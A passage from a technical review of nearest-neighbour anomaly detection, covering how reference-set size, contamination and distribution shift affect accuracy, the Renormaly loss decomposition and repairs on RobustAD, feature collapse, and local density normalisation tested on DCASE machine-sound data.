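One remedy is to average over many draws. *SetAD* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network trained to estimate how many known anomalies a small set contains. To score an input, the detector places it among seven randomly chosen examples from a mostly normal pool and records the network's output. It then replaces the input with each of about 30 other examples from the pool and subtracts their average output. It does this for 60 different sets of seven and averages the results. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of sets increased from 10 to 80, but Gao and colleagues chose 60 to save computing time.

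Removing the subtraction but still averaging over sets lowered the mean AUROC on ten tabular datasets only slightly, from 0.941 to 0.935. Set size affected accuracy on all ten, and the best size was always above two. On one dataset of face attributes, accuracy peaked at three and then declined. SetAD needs some labelled anomalies for training and doesn't compute a distance, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with kNN's. But the averaging step can also be applied to distance scores. For example, *What Remains Normal?* (2026) selects five separate sets of reference patches and takes the median of the five nearest-neighbour distances. Averaging removes only the variation that comes from which recordings are drawn from the pool, so it can't help if the pool has no start-up recordings.

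### Does more data help?

Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee for nearest-neighbour methods that score a point by its k-th distance or by the mean of its k nearest distances. They assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the stored data is anomalous, that normal data and anomalies occupy separate regions, and that normal data become denser away from the edge of their region. If the regions are far enough apart and $k/n$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, every normal point deep inside its region scores lower than every anomaly, so mistakes can occur only near the edge. More data bring the measured distances closer to their ideal values, so the conditions for the guarantee become easier to meet as n grows.

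In tests on more than 20,000 synthetic benchmark datasets, many of them deliberately hard, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours failed to beat random ranking convincingly by AUROC on 56.5% of the datasets. The local outlier factor (LOF) failed on 60.2%, and isolation forest, which splits the data at random until a point stands alone, failed on 55.2%. The nearest-neighbour score beat isolation forest on each of six datasets with 30 to 4,970 features.

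Other researchers argue that nearest-neighbour detectors reach their best accuracy at a finite reference set size and get worse as the set grows further. They randomly sample n reference points from data in which a share $\alpha$ of points is normal, and score each test point by its distance to the nearest reference point. In their analysis, three factors determine accuracy.

- *Contamination.* The chance that the sample contains no anomaly is $\alpha^n$, which falls as n grows.
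- *Coverage.* Each stored point represents the region around it, so more points describe the shape of normal data better.
- *Separation.* Anomalies' distances to their nearest stored point shrink as n grows, which can bring them closer to normal scores.

Their bounds on the average AUROC are, with $C_L$ and $C_U$ constant,

$$C_L\,\alpha^{n}\,G_L(n)\;\le\;\text{AUROC}\;\le\;C_U\,n\,\alpha^{n}\,G_U(n).$$

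The terms $G_L$ and $G_U$ measure separation using balls of equal radius around the stored normal points. $G$ is the difference between powers of two radii, the largest at which all the balls stay inside the normal region and the smallest at which they cover all the data, including anomalies. $G$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Leaving $G$ aside, $n\alpha^n$ peaks at $n=-1/\ln\alpha$, or about 10 examples if a tenth of the data are anomalous and 100 if a hundredth are.

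The argument finds a peak in an upper bound, which doesn't prove that accuracy peaks. The derivation also drops a term of order $(1-\alpha)n^2$, which at the supposed peak can be as large as the term it keeps. Using $\alpha^n$ assumes that any stored anomaly is harmful, although a stored anomaly hides only inputs that resemble it.

The experiments are more persuasive. They used eight datasets and drew their references from data that still contained anomalies. One detector averaged the nearest-neighbour distance over 100 samples of between 1 and 1,000 examples each. Another pooled the same number of examples into one reference and used k = √n. On seven of the eight datasets, the accuracy of both detectors peaked before the largest size. In the eighth, a record of e-mail connections, the anomalies lay very close to normal data, and accuracy was still rising at the largest size.

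In further tests on photographs of objects, the researchers raised the contamination from 25 anomalies to 553, which cut the share of normal examples from 98% to 67%. Errors increased and the best reference size fell. When they instead raised the number of normal clusters from 10 to 900, errors increased again but the best reference size rose, which they attribute to the larger share of normal examples the added clusters brought.

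The two positions are compatible because the experiments often violate the condition $k/n>\varepsilon$ in Gu and colleagues' theorem. With $k=\sqrt{n}$, $k/n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. If 2% of the data are similar anomalies ($\varepsilon=0.02$), the condition fails once $n$ reaches 2,500. The largest reference sets in these experiments had 100,000 examples.

The decline should vanish when the reference set is clean, the anomalies lie outside the region where normal data occur, and k grows slowly enough with n that $k/n$ falls to zero. Normal inputs' distances then shrink toward zero, while each anomaly's distance approaches its distance from the normal region. If the anomalies instead lie in sparse parts of the normal region, their distances shrink toward zero too, and the ranking approaches an ordering by reference density. A small reference set can sometimes give a better ranking than that. For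 a single round cluster, one stored example at the centre ranks inputs well, and extra examples with k = 1 mainly add noise. A larger k or averaging reduces that noise without discarding data.

### Anomalies in the reference

Suppose a recording of a faulty machine lies 5 units from every normal recording, but the reference set mistakenly includes one recording of the same fault, 0.2 units away. With k = 1, the fault scores 0.2 and looks normal. With k = 2, the k-th distance is 5, while the mean of the two distances is 2.6. If the reference set contains ten such recordings, the k-th distance stays small up to k = 10 and rises to 5 only at k = 11. In general, k has to exceed the number of similar anomalies in the reference set.

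The number of stored examples of a fault usually grows with the reference set. If 0.5% of collected recordings contain the fault, 1,000 recordings include about 5 examples and 100,000 include about 500. A fixed k between those two numbers works for the smaller collection but fails for the larger one. The rule k = √n works up to about 40,000 recordings, after which there are more than k stored faults. Gu and colleagues show the extreme case, in which the anomalies are identical. If at least k of the n data points are such anomalies, each has k copies at distance zero and receives the lowest possible score.

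Using k = 1 on their steel photographs, Kalantary and Khoramdel kept the reference set at 51,200 patches and replaced some normal patches with defective ones. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of alarms that are real over different thresholds. Replacing 0.5% of the patches, or 256 of them, lowered the AUPRC from 0.103 to 0.076. Replacing 20% lowered it to 0.059, so the first 256 patches accounted for about 60% of the drop. A likely reason is that the defects resemble one another, so a few in the reference set can hide many others.

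The researchers then added eight unchecked pictures to two clean ones. About 9.5% of the new patches overlapped a defect. To remove these, they measured each new patch's distance to the clean pictures and discarded the farthest 20%. This removed 78% of the defective patches, although most of the discarded patches were normal. On pictures they had not used to tune the method, two clean pictures alone gave an AUPRC of 0.098. Adding all the new patches lowered it to 0.092, while adding only the patches left after trimming raised it to 0.106. Using eight clean pictures raised it much further, to 0.141.

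Some detectors have no clean reference and compare the test images with one another. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this causes problems when several scans show the same abnormality, because the abnormal areas become each other's nearest neighbours. The CoDeGraph method looks for scans that share such a pattern and excludes the suspicious areas from the comparison. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) instead replaces the nearest distance with a summary of the distances to many patches, assuming that most patches are normal. That assumption fails when an abnormality is common enough to dominate the summary.

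### When a few images are enough

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, showed that a small reference set can work well when the embedding is good. They took embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, treated one class of a dataset as normal, and scored each test image by its mean squared distance to its k nearest reference images. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.925 with 5,000 reference images per class, and detection remained strong with only 10. On photographs of flowers, with 10 reference images per species, the AUROC averaged 0.939 over 20 species. The choice of k made little difference, though k = 2 was usually best.

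Replacing all 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a single average embedding lowered the AUROC only to 0.919. The network had evidently mapped each class to one compact cluster, which a few examples can describe. When nine of the ten classes counted as normal and the tenth as anomalous, the AUROC was only 0.717, even with the full reference set.

Bergman and colleagues also mixed anomalies into the reference set, and accuracy fell as the share of anomalies rose. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by discarding the half of the reference images that lay farthest from the others. They could discard that many because the method needed few reference images.

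More recent detectors do well with one image. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.961 on MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured objects, using one normal photograph of each kind of object. Its detector also trains a small network on top of the embedding, so nearest-neighbour distances alone might do worse. *SubspaceAD* (2026) lists 0.995 for AnomalyDINO, a nearest-neighbour detector, when it stores all the normal training photographs. Part of the difference may come from the methods rather than the number of photographs.

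When the detector works on patches, one photograph also supplies many reference examples. In the steel study, each photograph gave 6,400 patches, but these shared the same lighting and the same piece of steel, so they covered far less variation than 6,400 patches from different photographs would. In a single development run, the AUROC rose from 0.703 with one clean reference photograph to 0.818 with two, then fell to 0.795 with eight. On the photographs held back from tuning, the AUROC was higher with eight clean reference photographs (0.823) than with two (0.780). The peak at two in the development run was therefore probably due to which photographs the researchers happened to sample.

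### More source data or a few target examples

When the reference examples come from a different source than the target data, their origin matters more than their number. Adding source examples cannot close the gap between source and target, and it can even leave target inputs further above the threshold. As the reference set grows, distances for source inputs shrink, so a recalibrated threshold falls, while distances for target inputs stay about as large as the gap.

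Suppose in-distribution data follow a ten-dimensional normal distribution that shifts 10 units from the source. At a typical target point, the radius expected to contain one source example is about 7.3 with 10,000 source examples and 6.3 with 1,000,000. Using only ten target examples reduces it to 3.3. That is still more than twice the typical radius of 1.5 before the shift, so the old threshold would continue to flag nearly everything, and the operator would have to set a new one.

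The effect of the ten new examples also depends on how the operator adds them. If they join a million old ones and k is 1,000, the score barely changes, because the 1,000th neighbour is still an old example. A large k protects the detector from a few stored faults, but it also makes the detector ignore a few examples of new normal data. Cleaning by distance also tends to discard the new examples, because they lie farthest from the trusted ones. If the operator puts them in a separate reference set with a small k, the detector can use them immediately. But a single faulty recording among the ten can then make the detector miss every similar fault, so someone has to check them first.

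## Telling an outdated reference from lost information

A fall in AUROC after a shift can have two causes. The reference set may no longer describe normal data, in which case fresh normal examples can repair the detector. Or the embedding may no longer separate anomalies from normal inputs, in which case no reference set can help and the operator needs a different embedding. The fall looks the same in both cases. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell the two causes apart. In their tests on photographs of manufactured objects, the outdated reference caused nearly all of the loss.

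### Splitting the loss

Let $A_s$ be the detector's AUROC on source data and $A_t$ its AUROC on target data, both with the source reference. Let $A_t^{\text{ref}}$ be the AUROC on target data once normal target examples have updated the reference and nothing else has changed. The split also needs the highest AUROC that any score computed from the same embeddings could reach, written $A_s^*$ on the source and $A_t^*$ on the target. That ideal score may use full knowledge of what the anomalies look like. A distance score has no such knowledge, so it usually falls short. The loss $A_s-A_t$ is then exactly the sum of three parts:

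- *Information loss*, $A_s^*-A_t^*$, is the fall in the best achievable AUROC.
- *Reference-recoverable loss*, $A_t^{\text{ref}}-A_t$, is what the detector regains with the new reference.
- *Efficiency change*, $(A_t^*-A_t^{\text{ref}})-(A_s^*-A_s)$, is the growth in the detector's shortfall from the best achievable AUROC.

Suppose a detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and a new reference raises it to 0.92, while the best achievable AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.97. Of the 0.25 loss, the new reference recovers 0.22, and 0.01 is due to lost information. The remaining 0.02 is a change in efficiency, because the detector with its new reference is 0.05 below the best achievable value, compared with 0.03 originally.

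The recovered fraction is the share of the loss that the new reference removes:

$$\phi = \frac{A_t^{\text{ref}}-A_t}{A_s-A_t}.$$

In the example it is 0.22/0.25, or 0.88.

Nobody can measure the starred values directly, but the updated detector's AUROC bounds the information loss. It cannot exceed the best achievable AUROC, so $A_t^*$ is at least $A_t^{\text{ref}}$, and the information loss is at most $A_s^*-A_t^{\text{ref}}$. Since no AUROC exceeds 1, the loss in the example is at most 0.08. If the detector was poor to begin with, a high recovered fraction does not rule out a large information loss. A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.55 and returns to 0.75 has a recovered fraction of 1, but the information loss could be as high as 0.25.

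Computing any of these AUROCs requires labelled anomalies from the target, which operators rarely have, so the split is mainly useful to researchers with a benchmark.

### When a shift destroys information

Cao and colleagues also prove a proposition about which shifts lose information. If the disturbance depends neither on the picture nor on whether the object in it is defective, the shift cannot raise the best ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate. This is because anyone holding the source embeddings could simulate the disturbance and then apply any test that works on the shifted data.

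The two curves are equal if the shift applies the same invertible transformation to every input. The earlier Gaussian example met this condition because all the data moved by 5 units, so subtracting the new mean undid the shift completely. Invertibility matters because applying the same transformation to every picture can still merge values that used to differ. Overexposure, for example, can turn every bright shade into the same white.

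The second part of the proposition covers disturbances that vary from picture to picture. Normal embeddings follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, a defect adds a fixed offset $a$, and the disturbance adds a random vector with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The best ROC curve stays the same exactly when

$$\Sigma_n\,\Sigma^{-1}a = 0 .$$

The ideal score in this model depends only on the embedding's position along $\Sigma^{-1}a$, so the condition requires that the disturbance not vary along that direction. The mean $m$ doesn't appear in the condition, so a constant shift loses no information, however large.

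Suppose an embedding has two independent features, brightness and hue, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal pictures. A scratch lowers brightness by 3.

| Change in the lighting | Best achievable AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.983 |
| Every picture becomes brighter by 5 | 0.983 |
| Hue varies between pictures by an extra standard deviation of 2 | 0.983 |
| Brightness varies between pictures by an extra standard deviation of 2 | 0.829 |

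In the second row, the old reference would reverse the ranking, as in the Gaussian example, and a new reference fixes that. In the third row, hue carries no information about scratches, so the ideal score doesn't depend on it. An ordinary distance still includes hue and becomes noisier, which counts as an efficiency change. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to new pictures would partly correct this by giving hue less weight. In the last row, the flickering light hides the scratches, and no reference set can recover the lost information.

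The independence assumption can also fail. If a new lamp produces glare only on scratched metal, the shift adds information about defects, and the best AUROC can rise.

### Rebuilding the reference on RobustAD

The main experiment used the RobustAD dataset, which *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) introduced to test industrial detectors under real changes in conditions. Its photographs show metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags, each under source conditions and five or six others, for a total of 16 shifted domains.

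Cao and colleagues ran kNN detectors on embeddings from four pretrained networks, whose weights they left unchanged. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and WRN-50 is an ImageNet classifier. For each network, they selected the shifted domains where the detector's AUROC fell by at least 0.05. They then rebuilt the reference for each of these domains with 16 normal images from that domain. They also added 16 normal images to the source reference, so a larger reference could not explain the gain.

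| Network | Mean loss, in points | Median recovered fraction | Domains with at least half recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 9 of 9 |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 0.93 | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 0.99 | 11 of 11 |
| WRN-50 | 41.2 | 0.93 | 10 of 11 |

A loss of about 40 points would leave even a perfect detector with an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. Yet 16 pictures restored most of the loss in 39 of 40 cases. Losses this large also suggest that the detectors had been accurate on the source, in which case a high recovered fraction means that little information was lost.

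Four target pictures were enough to recover much of the loss with all four networks. The benchmark results average over shifted and unshifted domains. On RobustAD, PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector that stores a selection of normal patches, rose from 0.708 to 0.786 with one target picture and 0.848 with four. RAD, a newer detector of the same type that uses DINOv3, rose from 0.739 to 0.887 with four.

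Four target pictures helped less on AeBAD-S, the photographs of engine blades that Muhamath also used, raising PatchCore only from 0.711 to 0.731 and RAD from 0.745 to 0.760. One possible reason is that shift causes little of the difficulty there. The researchers' own method had its lowest AUROC on the unshifted blades (0.852) and its highest on those with a changed background (0.923). If the defects are hard to see even without shift, a new reference would not improve detection much. The embeddings probably still contain more useful information than RAD extracts, since the researchers' method reached 0.917 with the same network and number of target pictures.

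### Two repairs that need few target pictures or none

A factory may not have 16 checked pictures from every new setup, so Cao and colleagues developed corrections that need between zero and four. They apply these corrections to a detector made of two networks. The teacher network computes an embedding for each small square of a picture. The student network learns from normal source pictures to predict those embeddings when part of the picture is hidden. The residual is the teacher's embedding minus the student's prediction. On normal source pictures, the residual at each position stays near its training average, which serves as the reference. A defect moves the residual away from that average.

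The first repair uses source pictures only.

1. Make altered copies of normal source photographs, with seven changes of brightness, contrast, colour or shading and five changes of background.
2. Subtract the teacher's embeddings of each original from those of its copies, which leaves the effect of the alteration.
3. For each of the two kinds of alteration, find the 16 directions in which these differences are largest.
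4. For a new photograph, measure how far the residual departs from its training average along each direction, and take the median size over all positions.
5. If that median exceeds its usual value on source pictures, shrink the departures along that direction by the same factor at every position, until the median is back at the usual value.

The researchers call the square of the median the energy, so the procedure caps the energy at its source level. It relies on a change of lighting affecting nearly every position, while a defect usually affects only a few. A defect that covers fewer than half of the positions cannot push the median far. Suppose the usual size is 1, a dimmer lamp raises it to 4, and the residual at a scratch is 12. Capping multiplies both by 1/4, so the background returns to 1 and the scratch falls to 3, still three times as large as its surroundings. Removing these directions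 altogether would also erase the scratch along them, and doing so lowered the AUROC by 1.1 points on AeBAD-S and 1.8 on RobustAD compared with capping.

The second repair uses a few target pictures known to be normal. Their average residual $m$ differs from the source reference $\mu$ partly because of the shift and partly because a handful of pictures never matches the true average exactly. With $J$ pictures, a true target mean $\theta$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ of the target residuals,

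$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta-\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{J}.$$

The last term is sampling noise. The method estimates it and keeps only the share of the offset that the noise doesn't explain:

$$w = \max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma/J}{\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2}\right\}.$$

This is a James–Stein weight, named after two statisticians who showed around 1960 that shrinking a noisy average can bring it closer to the true value. If the squared shift is 4 and the noise in a single picture is 6, one picture gives a squared offset of about 10 and a weight of 0.4. Averaging four pictures reduces the noise to 1.5, so the squared offset falls to about 5.5 and the weight rises to 0.73.

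The method subtracts the weighted offset from each new residual. With two or more target pictures, it also reduces variation in the directions in which those pictures differ, because normal pictures evidently vary there. One picture is not enough to estimate the covariance, so the method uses the source covariance instead. The weight matters most in that case. Subtracting the full offset lowered AUROC by 1.7 points on both benchmarks with one picture, but changed it by at most half a point with four.

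### How much the repairs achieve

With no target pictures, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.876 on AeBAD-S and 0.854 on RobustAD, while the best of six competing detectors reached 0.795 and 0.746. The teacher and student alone account for more than half of that lead, scoring 0.841 and 0.830 without any correction. Capping added 3.5 and 2.4 points, though about a third of that gain also appeared with random directions. With four target pictures, the full method reached 0.917 and 0.913, against 0.873 and 0.887 for the best competitors. The corrections do little harm when nothing has shifted. On MVTec-AD, the method scored 0.992, half a point below the best detector.

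Neither repair can restore information that the embedding has lost. The first also misses any shift that the altered copies don't imitate, such as a new viewpoint. If a defect covers most of the picture, the procedure treats it as a change of lighting and shrinks it. Defects smaller than one of the teacher's squares remain hard to outline, and the correction can weaken the response to them.

Muhamath's results show that defects and shifts can be hard to tell apart by how widely they spread across a photograph. Muhamath's method, which also uses no target pictures, splits each photograph's residuals into a part made of a few patterns common to many positions and a part concentrated in certain positions. Only the second part counts toward the score. This raised the AUROC on AeBAD-S from 0.678 to 0.729, but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.780 on breakdown damage and from an average of 0.989 to 0.913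 on four kinds of undisturbed MVTec objects. Real defects often produced broad, regular patterns too, so the filter removed part of the evidence.

*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separately tests correction with a few pictures. The method takes two to eight normal target pictures, finds the directions in which these differ at each position, and removes those directions from both the reference and the test pictures. With eight pictures, it raised the average AUROC of seven detectors by 13.8 points across two benchmarks with deliberate shifts. The gain was much larger on MVTec AD 2, where the test pictures have new lighting, than on AeBAD-S. PatchCore, for example, gained 14.8 points on MVTec AD 2 and 2.2 on AeBAD-S. When the researchers excluded all test pictures of scenes they had used for correction, the gains shrank but mostly stayed positive. Some of the benefit may therefore come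 from using the same scenes for correction and testing.

Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the average target embedding at each position. This lowered the AUROC by 6.6 points on average, although it helped PatchCore. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the second repair in *Renormaly*, because the two operations differ. Han and colleagues subtract the same vector from the reference and test pictures, which leaves the offset between them unchanged. The score of PaDiM, which compares each position with its own mean and covariance, didn't change. Cao and colleagues instead move the test residuals toward a fixed reference.

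### Training features to resist the shift

Researchers first approached the problem by retraining the features. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, used a student network that reconstructs a teacher network's embeddings from a compressed summary. They trained it on each normal picture along with altered versions, and penalised differences between the summaries and between the final reconstructions. They left out alterations, such as shearing, that might turn a normal object into a defective one. At test time, they also adjusted the early features of each new picture toward those of a random training picture. They reported AUROC gains of more than 10% over earlier methods on shifted data, which included drawings and digits as well as factory photographs.

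Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Filter or Compensate* that this training discards too much information. The teacher's embeddings still reflect the lighting or style of a new picture but the student's do not, so the two differ on normal pictures and the score rises. Their method, FiCo, adds modules that restore this information to the student and others that filter out abnormal patterns.

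The *Renormaly* experiments compare these methods with PatchCore on the same WRN-50 network. When one target picture is available, PatchCore adds it to the reference data, while the two retrained methods train further on it.

| Method | AeBAD-S, no target pictures | AeBAD-S, one | RobustAD, no target pictures | RobustAD, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.786 |
| Cao, Zhu and Pang | 0.747 | 0.783 | 0.713 | 0.819 |
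| FiCo | 0.601 | 0.762 | 0.689 | 0.830 |
| Renormaly | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.827 |

Without target pictures, shift-resistant training improved results on RobustAD little or not at all, and a single target picture helped far more than the training had. This supports the view that the reference was the main problem. Retraining still has some value, since the retrained methods made better use of that picture than PatchCore, and FiCo finished slightly ahead of Renormaly. The comparison may also understate how well the learned competitors can perform, because the researchers used one recipe to train them all further instead of tuning each.

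Retraining can also aim to put more information about defects into the embedding. *ADPretrain* (2025) notes that ImageNet training never aimed to separate normal from abnormal, so it trains new features on a large industrial collection and substitutes them into five existing detectors. A detector needs this kind of change if its original embedding captures little information about a type of defect.

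### When training discards what a distance needs

An embedding can lack information before any shift occurs. Splitting the loss doesn't reveal this, because the split measures only what changes between source and target. If a network never represented a type of defect, its best AUROC is low on both source and target, so the information loss can be zero.

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is one way this might happen. Late in a classifier's training, each class's embeddings converge toward their mean, and the class means become evenly spaced. With ten classes, the means differ in only nine directions. If the network suppresses the other directions, an anomaly that differs from normal inputs in one of those may land almost exactly on a class mean and get a low distance score.

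Researchers disagree about how harmful collapse is. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that it helps classification but leaves networks unable to detect simple geometric structures in anomalous inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of feature directions in networks trained on a single domain. By contrast, *MahaVar* (2026) bases a Mahalanobis detector on the regular arrangement that collapse produces, because tight, evenly spaced classes make a precise reference.

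Ray (2026) tested this directly in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by training networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each embedding toward its class centre. With the penalty, classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC on three kinds of anomaly fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This evidence is weak because it compares one training run of each version, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 over five runs with the penalty, not much less than the 0.011 difference. Ray's detector also combines Mahalanobis distance with other signals and learns from examples of anomalies, so the result does not isolate the penalty's effect on distance-based detection.

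Tight classes can help detection because they make it easier to notice an input that falls between them. In earlier work, Sun and colleagues' kNN detector missed fewer anomalies with a network trained to pull same-class pictures together than with an ordinary one. Tight classes hurt detection when the network also pulls anomalies into them, which depends on the anomalies as much as on the training objective.

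### Beyond industrial photographs

The proposition holds for any data that meets its assumptions, but the recovered fractions come from three kinds of objects and four networks trained on broad collections of images. Changes of lighting and camera are also favourable cases, because they affect most pictures from a new setup in a similar way and don't change whether a flaw such as a scratch counts as a defect.

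The result should carry over best to data with similar shifts, such as recordings from a new microphone that alters every sound in the same way. It is less likely to hold where background noise varies between recordings and resembles the fault. The Kyoto network traffic was probably a different case, since XGBoost failed there even though it doesn't use a reference set. Fresh normal traffic might improve a distance score on such data, but the RobustAD results don't show by how much.

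## Reference sets that mix dense and sparse sources

An operator who adds a few fresh examples to an old reference set has many examples of the old condition and few of the new one. Neighbour distances are longer in the new condition, even if every example is normal, so one threshold may not suit both.

Suppose the earlier two-speed machine now has 990 reference recordings at its old speed and 10 at a new one, so the reference density is again 99 times higher around the more common speed. If density is constant within each cluster and k = 1, the detector flags a share $e^{-a}$ of normal inputs at the old speed and $e^{-a/99}$ at the new one, where $a$ is the expected number of reference recordings within the threshold distance of an old-speed input. If the operator sets the threshold for 5% false alarms on recordings in the same 99:1 mix, $a$ is about 3.2, and the false-alarm rate is 4% at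 the old speed and 97% at the new one. Because the overall rate is still 5%, the problem stays hidden until the machine runs more often at the new speed. If it runs there half the time, about half of all normal recordings set off an alarm.

Lowering the new speed's rate to 5% requires a threshold 1.57 times as long in ten dimensions and 9.6 times as long in two. The detector then misses many faults at the old speed. A single threshold works perfectly only if every anomaly has a longer neighbour distance than any normal input. Here, every fault would have to lie where the reference data is less than about 1/99 as dense as it is around the old speed. Zhu and colleagues call anomalies that fail this condition local anomalies. They are unusual for their dense surroundings but still have closer neighbours than normal points in a sparse region do.

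### Local density normalisation

*Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for unequal density by comparing the distance to each reference example with the spacing of the reference examples around that example. The method, local density normalisation (LDN), has four steps.

1. For each reference example $y$, find its K nearest neighbours $y_1,\dots,y_K$ in the reference set and store the mean distance to them.
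2. Measure the distance $D(x,y)$ from a new input $x$ to every reference example.
3. Divide each distance by the stored value for that reference example.
4. Take the smallest result as the score.

$$s_{\text{LDN}}(x)=\min_{y}\ \frac{D(x,y)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} D(y,y_j)}$$

A second version subtracts the stored value instead of dividing by it. Neither version needs retraining or labels for the condition each example came from. Step 1 happens before any input arrives.

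LOF also accounts for local density, but it chooses an input's neighbours by raw distance and compares densities afterwards. LDN adjusts the distances before choosing the neighbour. The table shows why the order matters. In this example, source recordings lie 0.2 from their nearest neighbour, target recordings lie 0.8 from theirs, and K is 1. The fifth column gives a simplified form of LOF, which divides the distance to the nearest recording by that recording's distance to its own nearest neighbour.

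| Input | Distance to source | Distance to target | Plain score | Nearest first, then divide | LDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, source | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faulty, source | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Normal, target | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal, target, near the source cluster | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The plain score ranks both normal target inputs above the fault. Dividing after choosing the neighbour corrects the score of the third input but not the fourth, whose nearest recording comes from the source. LDN corrects both, but a source fault in the position of the fourth input would also score 1.0, so LDN would miss it.

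Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, analysed how much unequal density harms the ranking. If $\mu$ is the gap between the mean log scores of anomalies and normal inputs, and $V_a$ and $V_n$ are the variances of the two groups, then

$$\text{AUROC}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+V_a+V_n}.$$

When a share $\lambda$ of the normal inputs comes from the source, $V_n$ is the weighted average of the variances within the two conditions plus $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the squared difference between their mean log scores. In the two-speed example, with both speeds equally common, the variance within each speed is $1.64/d^2$ and the difference between the speeds adds $5.28/d^2$. Unequal density therefore makes the variance of normal scores about four times as large for any dimension $d$.

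Wilkinghoff and Tan show that normalisation cancels the density and size of the reference set from the main term of the log score. The cancellation is complete only if both conditions have the same intrinsic dimension. Their derivation divides by the distances from the input to its neighbours, whereas LDN uses the distances around the reference example. The two sets of distances are similar for normal inputs but not for anomalies. The argument therefore explains why normal scores become comparable, but it does not explain why faults remain detectable.

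### Tests on machine sounds

The main evidence comes from the datasets of the DCASE Challenge, a yearly competition in detecting and classifying sounds. For each machine, the reference set has 990 normal clips from a source condition and 10 from a target condition. The conditions may differ in machine speed or load, microphone position or background noise. Detectors must use one threshold for both conditions without knowing each test clip's condition. The 2026 edition kept these rules, as Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) explain in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*.

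In the 2025 study, Wilkinghoff and colleagues tested LDN on the datasets from 2022 to 2025, which include recordings of fans, gearboxes, valves and toy cars with factory noise. Each machine had 100 test clips per condition, half of them anomalous. The researchers tested five systems. Three used embeddings from general audio networks (OpenL3, BEATs and EAT) without further training. The fourth used embeddings from a network they trained to tell machines and their settings apart, and the fifth averaged the scores of ten such networks. The figures below combine AUROC with partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, and are averaged over the five systems.

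| Method | Source | Target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.650 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| Extra target examples made by interpolation | 0.639 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| LOF | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Scores standardised separately per condition | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| LDN, dividing | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.615 |
| LDN, subtracting | 0.624 | 0.605 | 0.620 |

Dividing raised the target result by 8.0 points and lowered the source result by 4.0. The target gain ranged from 6.3 points with OpenL3 and EAT to 11.5 with the ten averaged networks. Standardising the scores did almost as well overall, but it required condition labels and the scores of all the test clips, so the detector couldn't judge a single clip by itself. Performance fell when the researchers estimated the standardisation statistics from training clips instead.

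Normalisation may lower the source AUROC partly because of how the challenge computes it. The AUROC for each condition compares that condition's normal clips with the anomalies of both conditions. A detector that could not recognise faults but gave every target clip a higher score than every source clip would reach 0.75 on the source and 0.25 on the target. Target clips have longer neighbour distances, so the plain distance gets some of this advantage on the source, and normalisation removes that advantage.

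Normalisation can also overcorrect. In *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a version that chooses the nearest neighbour first and then divides by that neighbour's mean distance to five others. With BEATs embeddings, it was the best of four scores on the target condition for four of seven machines. On the fan, it raised the target AUROC from 0.557 to 0.863 but lowered the source AUROC from 0.862 to 0.324. The fan's source recordings form an unusually compact cluster, with 90% of the variance of the whole reference set in 11 directions, compared with at least 40 for every other machine. Dividing by the tiny distances in that cluster turned small, harmless deviations into high scores.

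Zhou and Wang reduced the damage by standardising all four scores and taking the lowest, so that an input needed a high score from every method to count as anomalous. For the fan, this gave 0.581 on the source and 0.854 on the target.

The benefit varies between groups of machines too. In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, Mkrtchian (2026) wrote a separate implementation of LDN and tested it on the 2025 data. LDN with K = 1 raised the challenge's overall score from 0.558 to 0.610 on the eight evaluation machines but lowered it from 0.587 to 0.565 on the seven development machines. A team choosing its method by the development scores would therefore have rejected LDN.

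### When the neighbours lie outside the cluster

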